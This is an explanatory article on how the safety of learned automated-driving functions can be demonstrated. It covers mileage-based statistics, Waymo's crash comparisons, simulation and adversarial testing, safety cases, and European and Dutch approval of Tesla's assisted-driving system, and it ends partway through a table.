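Hodge and colleagues expect developers to specify in advance how the system responds to an alarm, how they assess its effects and how they correct the cause. Immediate responses include slowing down, leaving a larger gap, switching to a simpler driving function, asking a remote assistant and stopping. Asking for help and stopping carry their own risks, as Waymo's incidents in Austin and San Francisco showed.

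A cautious response only helps if the alarm comes early enough. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres and 2.3 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and 64 metres and 4.6 seconds from 100 km/h. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, the signal for a vehicle about to collide became clear only in the last second. An alarm that late could still reduce the impact speed but often would not prevent the collision.

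The car's response should also match the reliability of the alarm. A false alarm every seven minutes might be tolerable if the car only slows from 50 to 40 km/h, which shortens its braking distance from 16 to about 10 metres. The same rate would be unacceptable if each alarm made the car stop on a motorway. Developers could reserve stopping for strong evidence, such as a high novelty score together with an obstacle on the planned path. This would reduce needless stops, but the car would not stop for an unfamiliar obstacle that its perception had failed to register.

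## How much testing would show that the function is safe?

Even a good novelty monitor doesn't measure how often the car will crash. The most direct way to measure this is to let the car drive and count its crashes. The developer doesn't need a theory of why the function generalises, because the car meets each kind of situation as often as it occurs on the test roads. But serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance without one before the result is good evidence of safety.

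### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car fails with probability *r* in each mile, independently of all other miles. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). For a car with a higher failure rate, the chance is lower still. To show with confidence *C* that the rate is below *r*, a developer therefore needs enough failure-free miles that a car with rate *r* would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of completing them:

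e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

For 95 per cent confidence, the car must drive about 3/*r* miles without a failure, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. As with the test for a complete list of scenario types, passing does not make the claim 95 per cent probable.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule to American traffic, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They found that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

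A car that is safer than human drivers could also fail the test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the rate would have a 74 per cent chance. One death raises the required total to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers by a modest margin takes much longer. If *h* is the human rate and λ the car's true rate, the approximate distance is

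*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car better to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is better an 80 per cent chance of passing. Because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the distance. Kalra and Paddock give these results:

| What the test has to show with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
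|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is in fact 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For a car with 5 per cent fewer deaths, the distance is 215 billion miles. Large improvements take much less driving to demonstrate. A car that cuts deaths by 80 per cent has an 87 per cent chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, compared with 5 per cent for a car with the human death rate.

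### What engineers knew before the test

The zero-failure rule leaves out all other evidence about the car. Bayesian inference can include it, but normally requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) apply a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers make only a few claims about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those claims.

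Suppose that before the test, engineers consider it probable to degree θ that the car meets a design target ε, a failure rate well below the limit *r*. In the least favourable case, a car that meets the target has a rate of exactly ε. A car that misses it has a rate just above *r*, since a car only slightly over the limit is the hardest to expose by driving. After *n* failure-free miles, the probability that the car is within the limit is then at least

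θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*rn*))

If *r* is the human death rate and ε is a tenth of it, raising this probability to 95 per cent takes the following distances:

| Prior probability θ that the car meets the target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong prior evidence can thus shorten the 275-million-mile test by almost three quarters. But the engineers must already be 90 per cent sure that the car causes only a tenth as many deaths as human drivers, which is a stronger claim than the one they are testing. They might base this confidence on simulations, component tests and the record of earlier versions. If much of this evidence comes from the recordings used to train the function, it may have the same gaps as the training.

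A death during the test can undo the benefit. If the engineers allow that the car's rate could be exactly zero, the least favourable distribution puts all of θ at zero. A single death then rules out a rate of zero, so the guaranteed probability drops to zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on the rate, below which no car could plausibly go.

### What 271 million driverless miles show about injuries

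When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million every quarter. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

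Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. Waymo calculates the human rate from police reports in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, leaves out freeways, and adds an estimate for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

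An earlier edition of Waymo's figures, covering 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, gives more detail by city. The last column is the human rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries multiplied by Waymo's mileage.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Difference | Serious crashes expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
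| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% | 10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% | 30 |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% | 8 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% | 3 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% | 1 |

Injury crashes were 82 per cent rarer overall, a reduction that chance cannot explain. If we treat the human rate as exactly known, the 95 per cent interval is about 79 to 85 per cent. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 94 per cent rarer, but the interval is wider, at roughly 82 to 99 per cent, because there were only about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 50. For Atlanta, Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about one such crash over the same distance, and an equally safe fleet would have a 29 per cent chance of having none.

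Errors in the human benchmark are a bigger concern than chance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 per cent instead of 82. Waymo's cars also drive between trips with nobody inside to injure. These empty trips cannot explain most of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82 per cent rarer, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

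Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars evidently explains only a small part of the gap, although the drivers of these newer cars also include drunk and distracted people.

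Other studies reach similar results. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed analysis of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarises the findings as 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, but that the overall crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers.

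Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. Kalra and Paddock had expected that such evidence could be gathered, because injuries are frequent enough to measure.

### Why the number of deaths settles nothing yet

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* describes three fatal collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars. In two, human drivers hit an empty Waymo from behind, once in stationary traffic and once as it slowed to turn into a car park. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown against the side of an empty Waymo. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

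The pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026, outside the area and period that Waymo's figures cover. That leaves two deaths in 271.3 million miles. The national rate that Kalra and Paddock used would give about three. A fleet with that rate would have two or fewer deaths 43 per cent of the time, so the record is no evidence of an improvement. The 95 per cent interval for Waymo's own rate runs from 0.09 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth of the national rate to more than twice that rate.

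Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly the mileage that the zero-failure rule requires. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so Waymo's count must include them too, even though one could argue that its cars caused none. This national rate is only a rough benchmark, because it covers motorways and country roads and measures deaths per mile, whereas Waymo's own comparisons count vehicles involved in a crash. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low.

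The reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths more likely, since speeding, drunk driving and distraction contribute to both. But it would be a poor guide to deaths if the software had a rare fault that was usually fatal. A fault that caused one death every 100 million miles would add only about three crashes to the 182 with injuries, but if the software otherwise matched human drivers, it would roughly double the expected number of deaths compared with the national rate.

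### After an update or in a new city

The zero-failure rule assumes that *r* stays the same throughout the test. Waymo changes its software regularly and combines the miles from all versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on road safety, but no single version drove all 271 million miles.

A large fleet can check fairly quickly whether an update causes more injuries. Suppose an update doubles the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over 10 million miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in about two and a half weeks, the expected number of injury crashes rises from about 7 to about 13. If the developer investigates whenever there are 12 or more, it will investigate about 4 per cent of harmless updates and about 69 per cent of updates that double the rate. The check works only after the update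 has been on the road, and it would be useless for deaths. It would also have missed the fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, because that fault led to citations but no known collisions.

The record of earlier versions still provides some evidence about a new one, and conservative Bayesian inference offers a way to use it. That record can raise θ if engineers can justify a probability that the update made nothing worse. This probability is harder to justify when they have retrained more of the network, because two networks with the same training data and the same test score can behave differently on inputs outside the test.

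A new city changes the mix of situations. The table above shows how much this matters, with the reduction in injury crashes ranging from 62 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in the San Francisco area. The mix can also shift within the same cities. Between March and June 2026 Waymo's cumulative rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but the human benchmark also fell, from 3.91 to 3.77, which suggests that the fleet was driving more on easier streets. Waymo notes that its five cities have practically no snow, so even a billion more miles there would provide little evidence about winter driving in Denver.

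*A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) criticises mileage-based limits for ignoring how difficult the driving is. In its example, a car drives one mile from the Empire State Building to Times Square without a collision. The zero-failure rule gives the same limit whether the car drives in the evening rush hour or on empty streets at three in the morning. The paper's alternative uses driving data to construct a set of conditions, defined by quantities such as speeds and distances to other road users, and then calculates an upper limit on the probability that the car leaves this set. A developer can then state where a result applies, which a total in miles doesn't show. The method still requires the data to follow the distribution of the traffic in which the car will drive.

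### Making rare events common

Most miles contain nothing that could cause a crash. Importance sampling saves time by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correcting for the exaggeration. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate after *n* simulated scenarios is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all scenarios that ended in a crash

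Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one scenario out of 10,000, and the function crashes in 1 per cent of these cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then one in a million. Estimating this to within 20 per cent takes about 96 crashes, and therefore 96 million ordinary scenarios. If the simulator instead makes half of all scenarios dangerous cut-ins, each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A test of 19,200 scenarios, which is 5,000 times faster, then contains about 9,600 cut-ins and 96 crashes. The estimated crash rate is 96 × 0.0002 / 19,200, which is again one in a million.

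The saving depends on knowing *p* and choosing a good *q*. If dangerous cut-ins really occur once in 5,000 scenarios, the estimate is half the true rate, and more simulation will not correct it. A poor choice of *q* causes a less obvious error. Suppose the function also crashes every time a lorry sheds its load in front of it, which happens once in a million scenarios. The true crash rate is now two in a million. Because cut-ins take up half of the test, lost loads occur only once in two million simulated scenarios, and a test of 19,200 has a 99 per cent chance of containing none. The estimate will then be about one in a million, apparently accurate to within 20 per cent. Weng and colleagues note that the accuracy of such a test depends heavily on how well the tester has estimated which scenarios are important, and that this is usually impossible to prove.

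Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the cars surrounding an automated car to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Most moments in a drive don't affect whether a crash follows, so they trained the surrounding cars only on the moments that do. They then tested a real automated car in simulated traffic on two test tracks. They report that their method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving does. A speed-up of this size would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. However, the speed-up applies to the traffic in their model, and the estimated crash rate is only as realistic as that model.

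### Searching for failures

A developer who wants to find faults rather than measure a rate doesn't need the weights. An adversarial search changes scenarios step by step and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a failure. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied such a search to the planner in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. That planner consists mainly of hand-written code.

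Kim and colleagues extracted 80 possible transitions between driving situations from the code, such as from following a lane to stopping at a stop sign, and defined 32 kinds of behaviour for other vehicles. Their program combined these transitions and behaviours into scenarios, ran each one in a simulator, and altered the most promising ones to produce the next round. It recorded a failure when the car collided, got stuck or did not reach its destination. Of 20,635 test cases, 520 showed hazardous behaviour, which they traced to 15 causes. They corrected four of these causes, and the corresponding failures disappeared.

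The search deliberately looked for trouble, so the share of failures, about 2.5 per cent, does not estimate how often Apollo fails in traffic. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the car may be safe or the search may be weak. With hand-written code, testers can at least measure how much of it the tests reached, which here was 63 per cent of the planner's decision branches. A neural network has no such branches for traffic situations, so its testers cannot tell in this way what they have missed.

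The simulator also limited the search. Kim and colleagues explain that they could not test some transitions because of differences between the simulator's maps and Apollo's, including missing annotations. They tested none that led into or out of Apollo's routine for yield signs, so the 520 failures contain no information about that routine.

### What the generator leaves out

Much like the bounds of learning theory, a result from importance sampling holds only for the distribution that supplies the scenarios. A scenario with zero probability in the test contributes nothing to the estimate, however many scenarios the simulator runs and however often the function would fail in it.

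Developers can test a driving function on reconstructions of real crashes instead of invented scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure in road tests. But the reconstructions include only situations in which human drivers crashed, so they cannot reveal fatal mistakes that the software might make where people drive safely.

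A learned simulator can produce more variety by generating drives that nobody recorded. Researchers train it on recordings of traffic until its simulated road users behave like real ones. In *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) did this for vehicles at roundabouts. Recordings contain very few crashes, so they used separate information about crash frequencies to make the simulated traffic crash about as often as real traffic. Most rare situations have no comparable statistic to calibrate against.

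The simulator is also a learned function, so everything that limits generalisation from recordings also limits the traffic it generates. This is a particular problem if a company trains its simulator and its driving function on the same recordings. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation and the recordings lack 100 of them. The simulator may never produce these 100, so the test may omit the situations in which the function is most likely to fail because it has not practised them. If a second fleet's recordings also lacked 100 kinds, independently of the first, a simulator trained on those recordings would lack only about 10 of the 100 that the function has not practised. In practice the overlap would be larger, because two fleets in the same country tend to miss the same things. Training the simulator on general video as well might narrow the gap, but a tester would still have to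 know how often each added situation occurs in traffic and whether the simulated road users react realistically in it.

Leaving even a very rare situation out of a simulator can distort an estimate of deaths. Suppose a simulated test gives a correct rate of one death per 100 million miles for the situations the simulator can produce. If it leaves out a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles and is fatal one time in five, the true rate is three deaths per 100 million miles instead of one. No number of simulated miles would reveal this, whereas a fleet that drove 275 million real miles would encounter the situation about 27 times.

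## How is safety argued when the evidence is incomplete?

No fleet has yet driven far enough to measure precisely how often a learned driving function causes a death, and no simulator contains every situation in which it might cause one. A developer who wants to put the car on the road therefore has to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence and explain why they are enough together. Engineers set out this explanation in a safety case, which *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes as a structured set of arguments, backed by evidence, that others can audit.

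### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in daylight on these streets". The developer divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. Many developers draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, where claims are "goals", the reasoning that divides them is a "strategy" and the evidence is a "solution". Boxes at the side record the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it.

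Suppose the evidence for "the car stops at red lights" is 3,000 junction tests without a failure. This supports the claim only if the test junctions resemble those in the operational design domain and the car on the road runs the tested software. The test results don't establish either assumption, so each needs separate support. A defeater is safety engineers' term for a specific reason to doubt a step in an argument. A software update is a defeater for the second assumption until someone shows that it changed nothing relevant, as Waymo's school-bus fault illustrates.

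Four documents guide developers in writing safety cases. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example because a network misreads an unusual vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. AMLAS, a method the University of York published in 2021, covers the machine-learned part of a system.

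| Document | Training data | Unknown situations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Guidance on machine learning in an annex | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set requirements for the data, analyse how gaps in them could cause harm, maintain them after release | Look for weaknesses of the trained function and monitor it in use |
| UL 4600 | Argue that the data suit the intended use | Track measurements that would reveal a false claim or assumption, before and after release |
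| AMLAS | Justify the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | Test on separate data that the training team has not seen, and plan for wrong outputs in use |

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the car or restrict the conditions in which it drives so that the ones they find no longer cause unacceptable harm. Developers have difficulty telling how many remain unknown. A Good-Turing estimate gives the share of traffic in scenario classes not yet seen, but not how much of that share is hazardous.

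None of the four documents sets a maximum failure rate for a learned function or a minimum for its training data. A developer who follows them has to explain why the remaining gaps are acceptable, and an assessor can still disagree.

### Burton's specification paradox

A claim in a safety case needs a specification, a statement of what the car should do that is precise enough to check. *Mind the Gaps* (Simon Burton, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, 2020) describes a "semantic gap" between what people expect of an autonomous system and what its engineers can specify, and traces it to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Human drivers fill in what the rules leave out, so when the car makes the decisions, someone has to supply what the driver used to.

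Society expects a car not to hurt people or animals if it can reasonably avoid it. Engineers have to turn "reasonably" into distances, speeds and braking forces, and "animals" into a list or a size. The people who label the training images then need rules for cases such as a child in a costume or a person lying down. Each step can lose part of what society expects, so a function that matches every label may still not meet that expectation.

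Burton also points to a paradox. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can specify what makes an arrangement of pixels a pedestrian, but to argue that the network is safe, they must check it against such a specification.

The paradox is less severe for outcomes than for methods, because an outcome can be far simpler to specify than the function that achieves it. Nobody can write down how to recognise a pedestrian in an image, but anyone can specify that the car must not touch one. A simulator has every object's position, so it can check this automatically, and people can check it on a test track. But someone still has to choose the test situations, and the semantic gap reappears in that choice. If no test includes a person lying in the road, the test programme does not check whether the car avoids such a person.

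### One claim worked through

No car could meet the claim "the vehicle yields to any person or animal entering its lane". A deer may leap out ten metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 100 km/h and needs 64 metres to stop. The claim also covers pigeons, and braking hard for a pigeon on a motorway would be more dangerous than driving on. A developer might narrow the claim to cover only people and animals larger than a cat, and only when they enter the lane far enough ahead for the car to stop. The excluded cases can still occur, so the deer at ten metres needs its own claim, perhaps that the car brakes as hard as it safely can.

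*Test results.* Suppose the developer tests 3,000 such crossings, drawn independently from the crossings that occur in the domain, and the car yields every time. The zero-failure rule then gives 95 per cent confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 crossings of this kind. If the tests included people, dogs and deer but no pigs, they are weak evidence of how the car handles pigs. Two of the models in Fail2Drive handled pigs worse than deer.

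*Coverage figures.* Suppose also that the fleet has recorded 10,000 crossings, sorted into classes, and that ten of these classes occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is then that one in 1,000 future crossings will belong to a class missing from the data. From this the developer can estimate how often the car will face a crossing for which there is no direct evidence, but not whether it will yield. Because the estimate is based on only ten classes, it could easily be wrong by a third or more.

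A novelty monitor can recognise some crossings that the training scenarios did not cover and slow the car. It will miss others, such as a dark animal that the network represents much like empty road. Its false alarms also limit how strongly the car can respond.

*A rule-based fallback.* In what engineers call a doer/checker architecture, a complex function drives while a simpler module checks it and can overrule it. The checker might brake whenever the distance *d* to the nearest solid object in the car's path is too short:

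*d* ≤ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

- *v* is the car's speed.
- *t* is the delay before the brakes act.
- *a* is the deceleration when they do.

At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the checker brakes for anything stationary within about 23 metres. This rule doesn't depend on what the object is, so it applies to a pig as well as a person. Engineers can also read the rule and prove properties of it.

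The proof doesn't cover the measurements the rule receives. A laser scanner may get only a weak reflection from dark fur, and a child running towards the lane is not in the car's path until the last moment. If the rule instead uses the learned perception module's list of objects, it can't react to anything missing from that list. The rule may also brake for a floating plastic bag. Engineers can make it ignore weak or brief signals, but then it will miss some animals.

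### What happens when the safeguards share a blind spot

Assume, pessimistically, that the learned function never yields in an uncovered crossing. Assume also that either safeguard can prevent the collision on its own, so that the car fails only if both of them do:

P(collision course) = P(*U*) × P(*M* | *U*) × P(*F* | *U* and *M*)

- *U* means that the crossing is of a kind that the data do not cover.
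- *M* means that the monitor misses it.
- *F* means that the fallback fails as well.

If P(*U*) = 0.001 and each safeguard fails one time in ten, independently of the other, the probability of an unprotected crossing is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.00001. A fleet that meets 10,000 crossings a day would have one unprotected crossing every ten days on average. But whatever makes an animal hard for one safeguard to recognise may also make it hard for the other. If darkness, rain or an unusual shape raises both conditional failure rates to one half, the probability becomes 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.00025. This is 25 times higher, and the fleet would have two or three unprotected crossings a day.

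Testing the two safeguards separately may not reveal that they fail together. Each could miss one uncovered crossing in ten, as its own tests suggest, but if both miss the same ones, the combined failure rate is 0.0001 per crossing instead of 0.00001. A developer therefore needs to run both on the same scenes and count how often they fail together. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that this happens in fewer than one uncovered crossing in 100 takes about 300 uncovered crossings without a joint failure. If one crossing in 1,000 is uncovered, the fleet would meet that many in a month, so collecting them is feasible. However, someone has to identify afterwards which crossings were uncovered, and the developer must not use them to adjust the safeguards before the test.

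The arrangement of the safeguards also matters. If the fallback starts only when the monitor raises an alarm, the car is unprotected whenever either one fails. With independent failure rates of one in ten, this happens in 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent of uncovered crossings. The overall figure is then 0.00019, almost as high as with the shared blind spots.

Developers can reduce the overlap by using different sensors and training data for the two safeguards. This helps only where the causes of failure differ. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade cameras and laser scanners at once.

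The favourable figure of 0.00001 includes only the risk from uncovered crossings. For familiar crossings, the 3,000 tests put an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate, which is a hundred times higher. If the fallback also catches nine in ten of those failures, the limit drops to one in 10,000, which is still ten times the calculated risk from uncovered crossings. A developer could tighten this limit by running more tests. The estimate for uncovered crossings is harder to improve because it depends on an assumption about how failures coincide.

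### A safety case for SimLingo and Wayve's argument

Yu and colleagues built a safety case for SimLingo, the language-based model that lost almost a third of its success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes. They focused mainly on the hazard of a passenger telling the car in words to do something unsafe, such as reverse when someone is standing behind it. Older driving systems do not have this hazard.

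They begin with a standard hazard analysis, which lists what the system should do and how each function could fail in each driving situation, then rates how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They add "safe events", which describe what should happen after a harmless instruction. They then turn the results into two reusable templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. The second template is necessary because a car that refused every instruction might never reach its destination.

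The top claim of the safety argument is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The diagram's context boxes limit this claim to SimLingo running in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as its sensor and with other vehicles and pedestrians behaving randomly. A reader of the diagram can therefore see at once that the claim is much narrower than it sounds.

The nine driving situations in the analysis are being at an intersection, staying at a constant speed, and seven manoeuvres such as changing lanes and reversing. They all describe what the car is doing and omit what is in front of it. The claim about people and animals would have to fit under "slowing down" or "stopping", and neither distinguishes a familiar obstacle from an unfamiliar one.

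The safety case also includes the goal that SimLingo processes camera information properly. Fail2Drive found that SimLingo often mistook pedestrians walking along the lane for a vehicle, which is a defeater for this goal. Yu and colleagues intend safety engineers to extend the templates when they find such deficits. Engineers could easily add a branch for unfamiliar road users, but the available evidence would count against its claim.

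In a 2021 paper, Hawke and colleagues at Wayve argued for building learned drivers, not for the safety of one particular car. In a safety case, their objection to fixed lists of object types would be a reason to expect a learned function to handle more situations, but the developer would still have to measure how many it handles and what happens in the others.

Wayve's later publications describe tools that could produce such evidence. GAIA-1 (2023) and GAIA-2 (2025) are learned models that generate driving video, and GAIA-2 lets engineers control conditions such as the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. Generated video could supply thousands of crossings on wet roads at night, but the generator may share the driving function's blind spots if both learned from the same recordings. LINGO-2 (2024) combines driving with a spoken-style commentary, which, like other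 written reasoning, may not reflect what determines the car's path.

SimLingo's safety case is better structured, while Wayve's work offers more ways to produce evidence. A developer needs both, and the safety case must include an argument that the generated scenes are realistic enough to count as evidence.

### What European regulators accept

Regulators have to decide whether to approve automated driving systems before every uncertainty is resolved. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first type-approval framework for these systems, deals with behaviour that no one can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. Eriksson builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three kinds of opacity: companies keep algorithms secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to understand them, and machine learning works on a scale that people can't follow.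 He adds a fourth, which arises when a system interacts with an open physical environment, so that even a regulator with full access to the weights would not know what the car will do in future traffic.

He identifies three changes in how regulators work. They limit approval to an operational design domain, so the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is safe in fewer situations. They test the behaviour of the whole system in scenarios instead of examining how each component works. They also rely more on road tests and on surveillance after the vehicle reaches the market, which makes testing a system harder to separate from using it.

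The regulation suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify other criteria. Showing this by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours, so manufacturers have to rely on other evidence before approval.

Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainties and that regulators keep adjusting the rules and the technology after release. He calls this a real-world experiment with the public as its subjects. No approval procedure could avoid this entirely, since some situations will occur only once the cars are in use. But a good experiment needs measurements, a standard for judging them and a rule for when to stop. Monitoring after approval is a reasonable answer to incomplete evidence if regulators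 collect data that could show the system is unsafe, and act on them. One of the main issues in the dispute over Tesla is whether outsiders can check that regulators do this.

### Tesla's exemption

Tesla's system, formerly called FSD (Supervised) and now Tesla Assisted Driving, steers, accelerates and brakes in cities and on motorways, but a human driver must supervise it. The rules for driver assistance, mainly UN Regulation 171, therefore apply to it instead of Regulation 2022/1426. Because the system goes beyond those rules, Tesla applied for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says an applicant must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the current requirements demand.

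The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026. According to TimesLIVE's *Tesla seeks EU nod for self-driving tech* (2026), the RDW does not plan to publish details of the tests, citing rules on commercially sensitive information. Eleven other EU countries have since recognised the approval, although Italy still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

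For approval across the EU, at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the population, must vote in favour in committee. CNA's *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting* reports that the draft agenda for 15 December 2026 mentions a "possible vote". No vote had taken place by 4 December, when Emirates 24|7's *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reported that France would vote yes. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the twelve countries that already allow the system, together with Germany and France, would have 62.4 per cent of the population. At least one more country would have to join them.

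A country that recognises the Dutch approval does not have to vote for it. If the proposal fails, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). If it passes, the European Commission must take steps to adapt the general rules for assistance systems, so the vote would affect more than one manufacturer.

### The Dutch case and the objections to it

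RDW gives its reasons for approving the system in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It assessed the system for more than 18 months and carried out over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, totalling more than 3,000 hours. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven by test vehicles in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the system. RDW concluded that the system meets the requirements and, because it monitors the driver closely, is at least as safe as other assistance systems. In April, RDW had called it safer than those systems.

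The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, disputes this conclusion. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), it argues that research has found no convincing evidence that driver assistance adds to the benefits of automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, which are already mandatory. ETSC also asked RDW to publish its evidence and to say whether it had tested the system at night and in other EU countries.

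RDW, Tesla and ETSC disagree partly because they use different comparisons. RDW compares Tesla's system with other assistance systems, while Tesla compares it with people driving Tesla cars without it. ETSC asks whether it improves on a modern car with the mandatory safety equipment. The system could be at least as safe as its competitors and still add no safety benefit beyond emergency braking, so RDW's conclusion, even if correct, doesn't answer ETSC's question.

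Tesla's figures for the Netherlands, reported in AutoWeek's *Zelfrijdende Tesla's in Nederland 3,5 keer minder vaak*, allow a rough check. CNA's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* gives the period as 10 April to 5 June 2026.

| Roads | With the system | Without the system | Collisions expected at the rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0 collisions in 16.6 million km | 33 in 158.7 million km | 3.5 |
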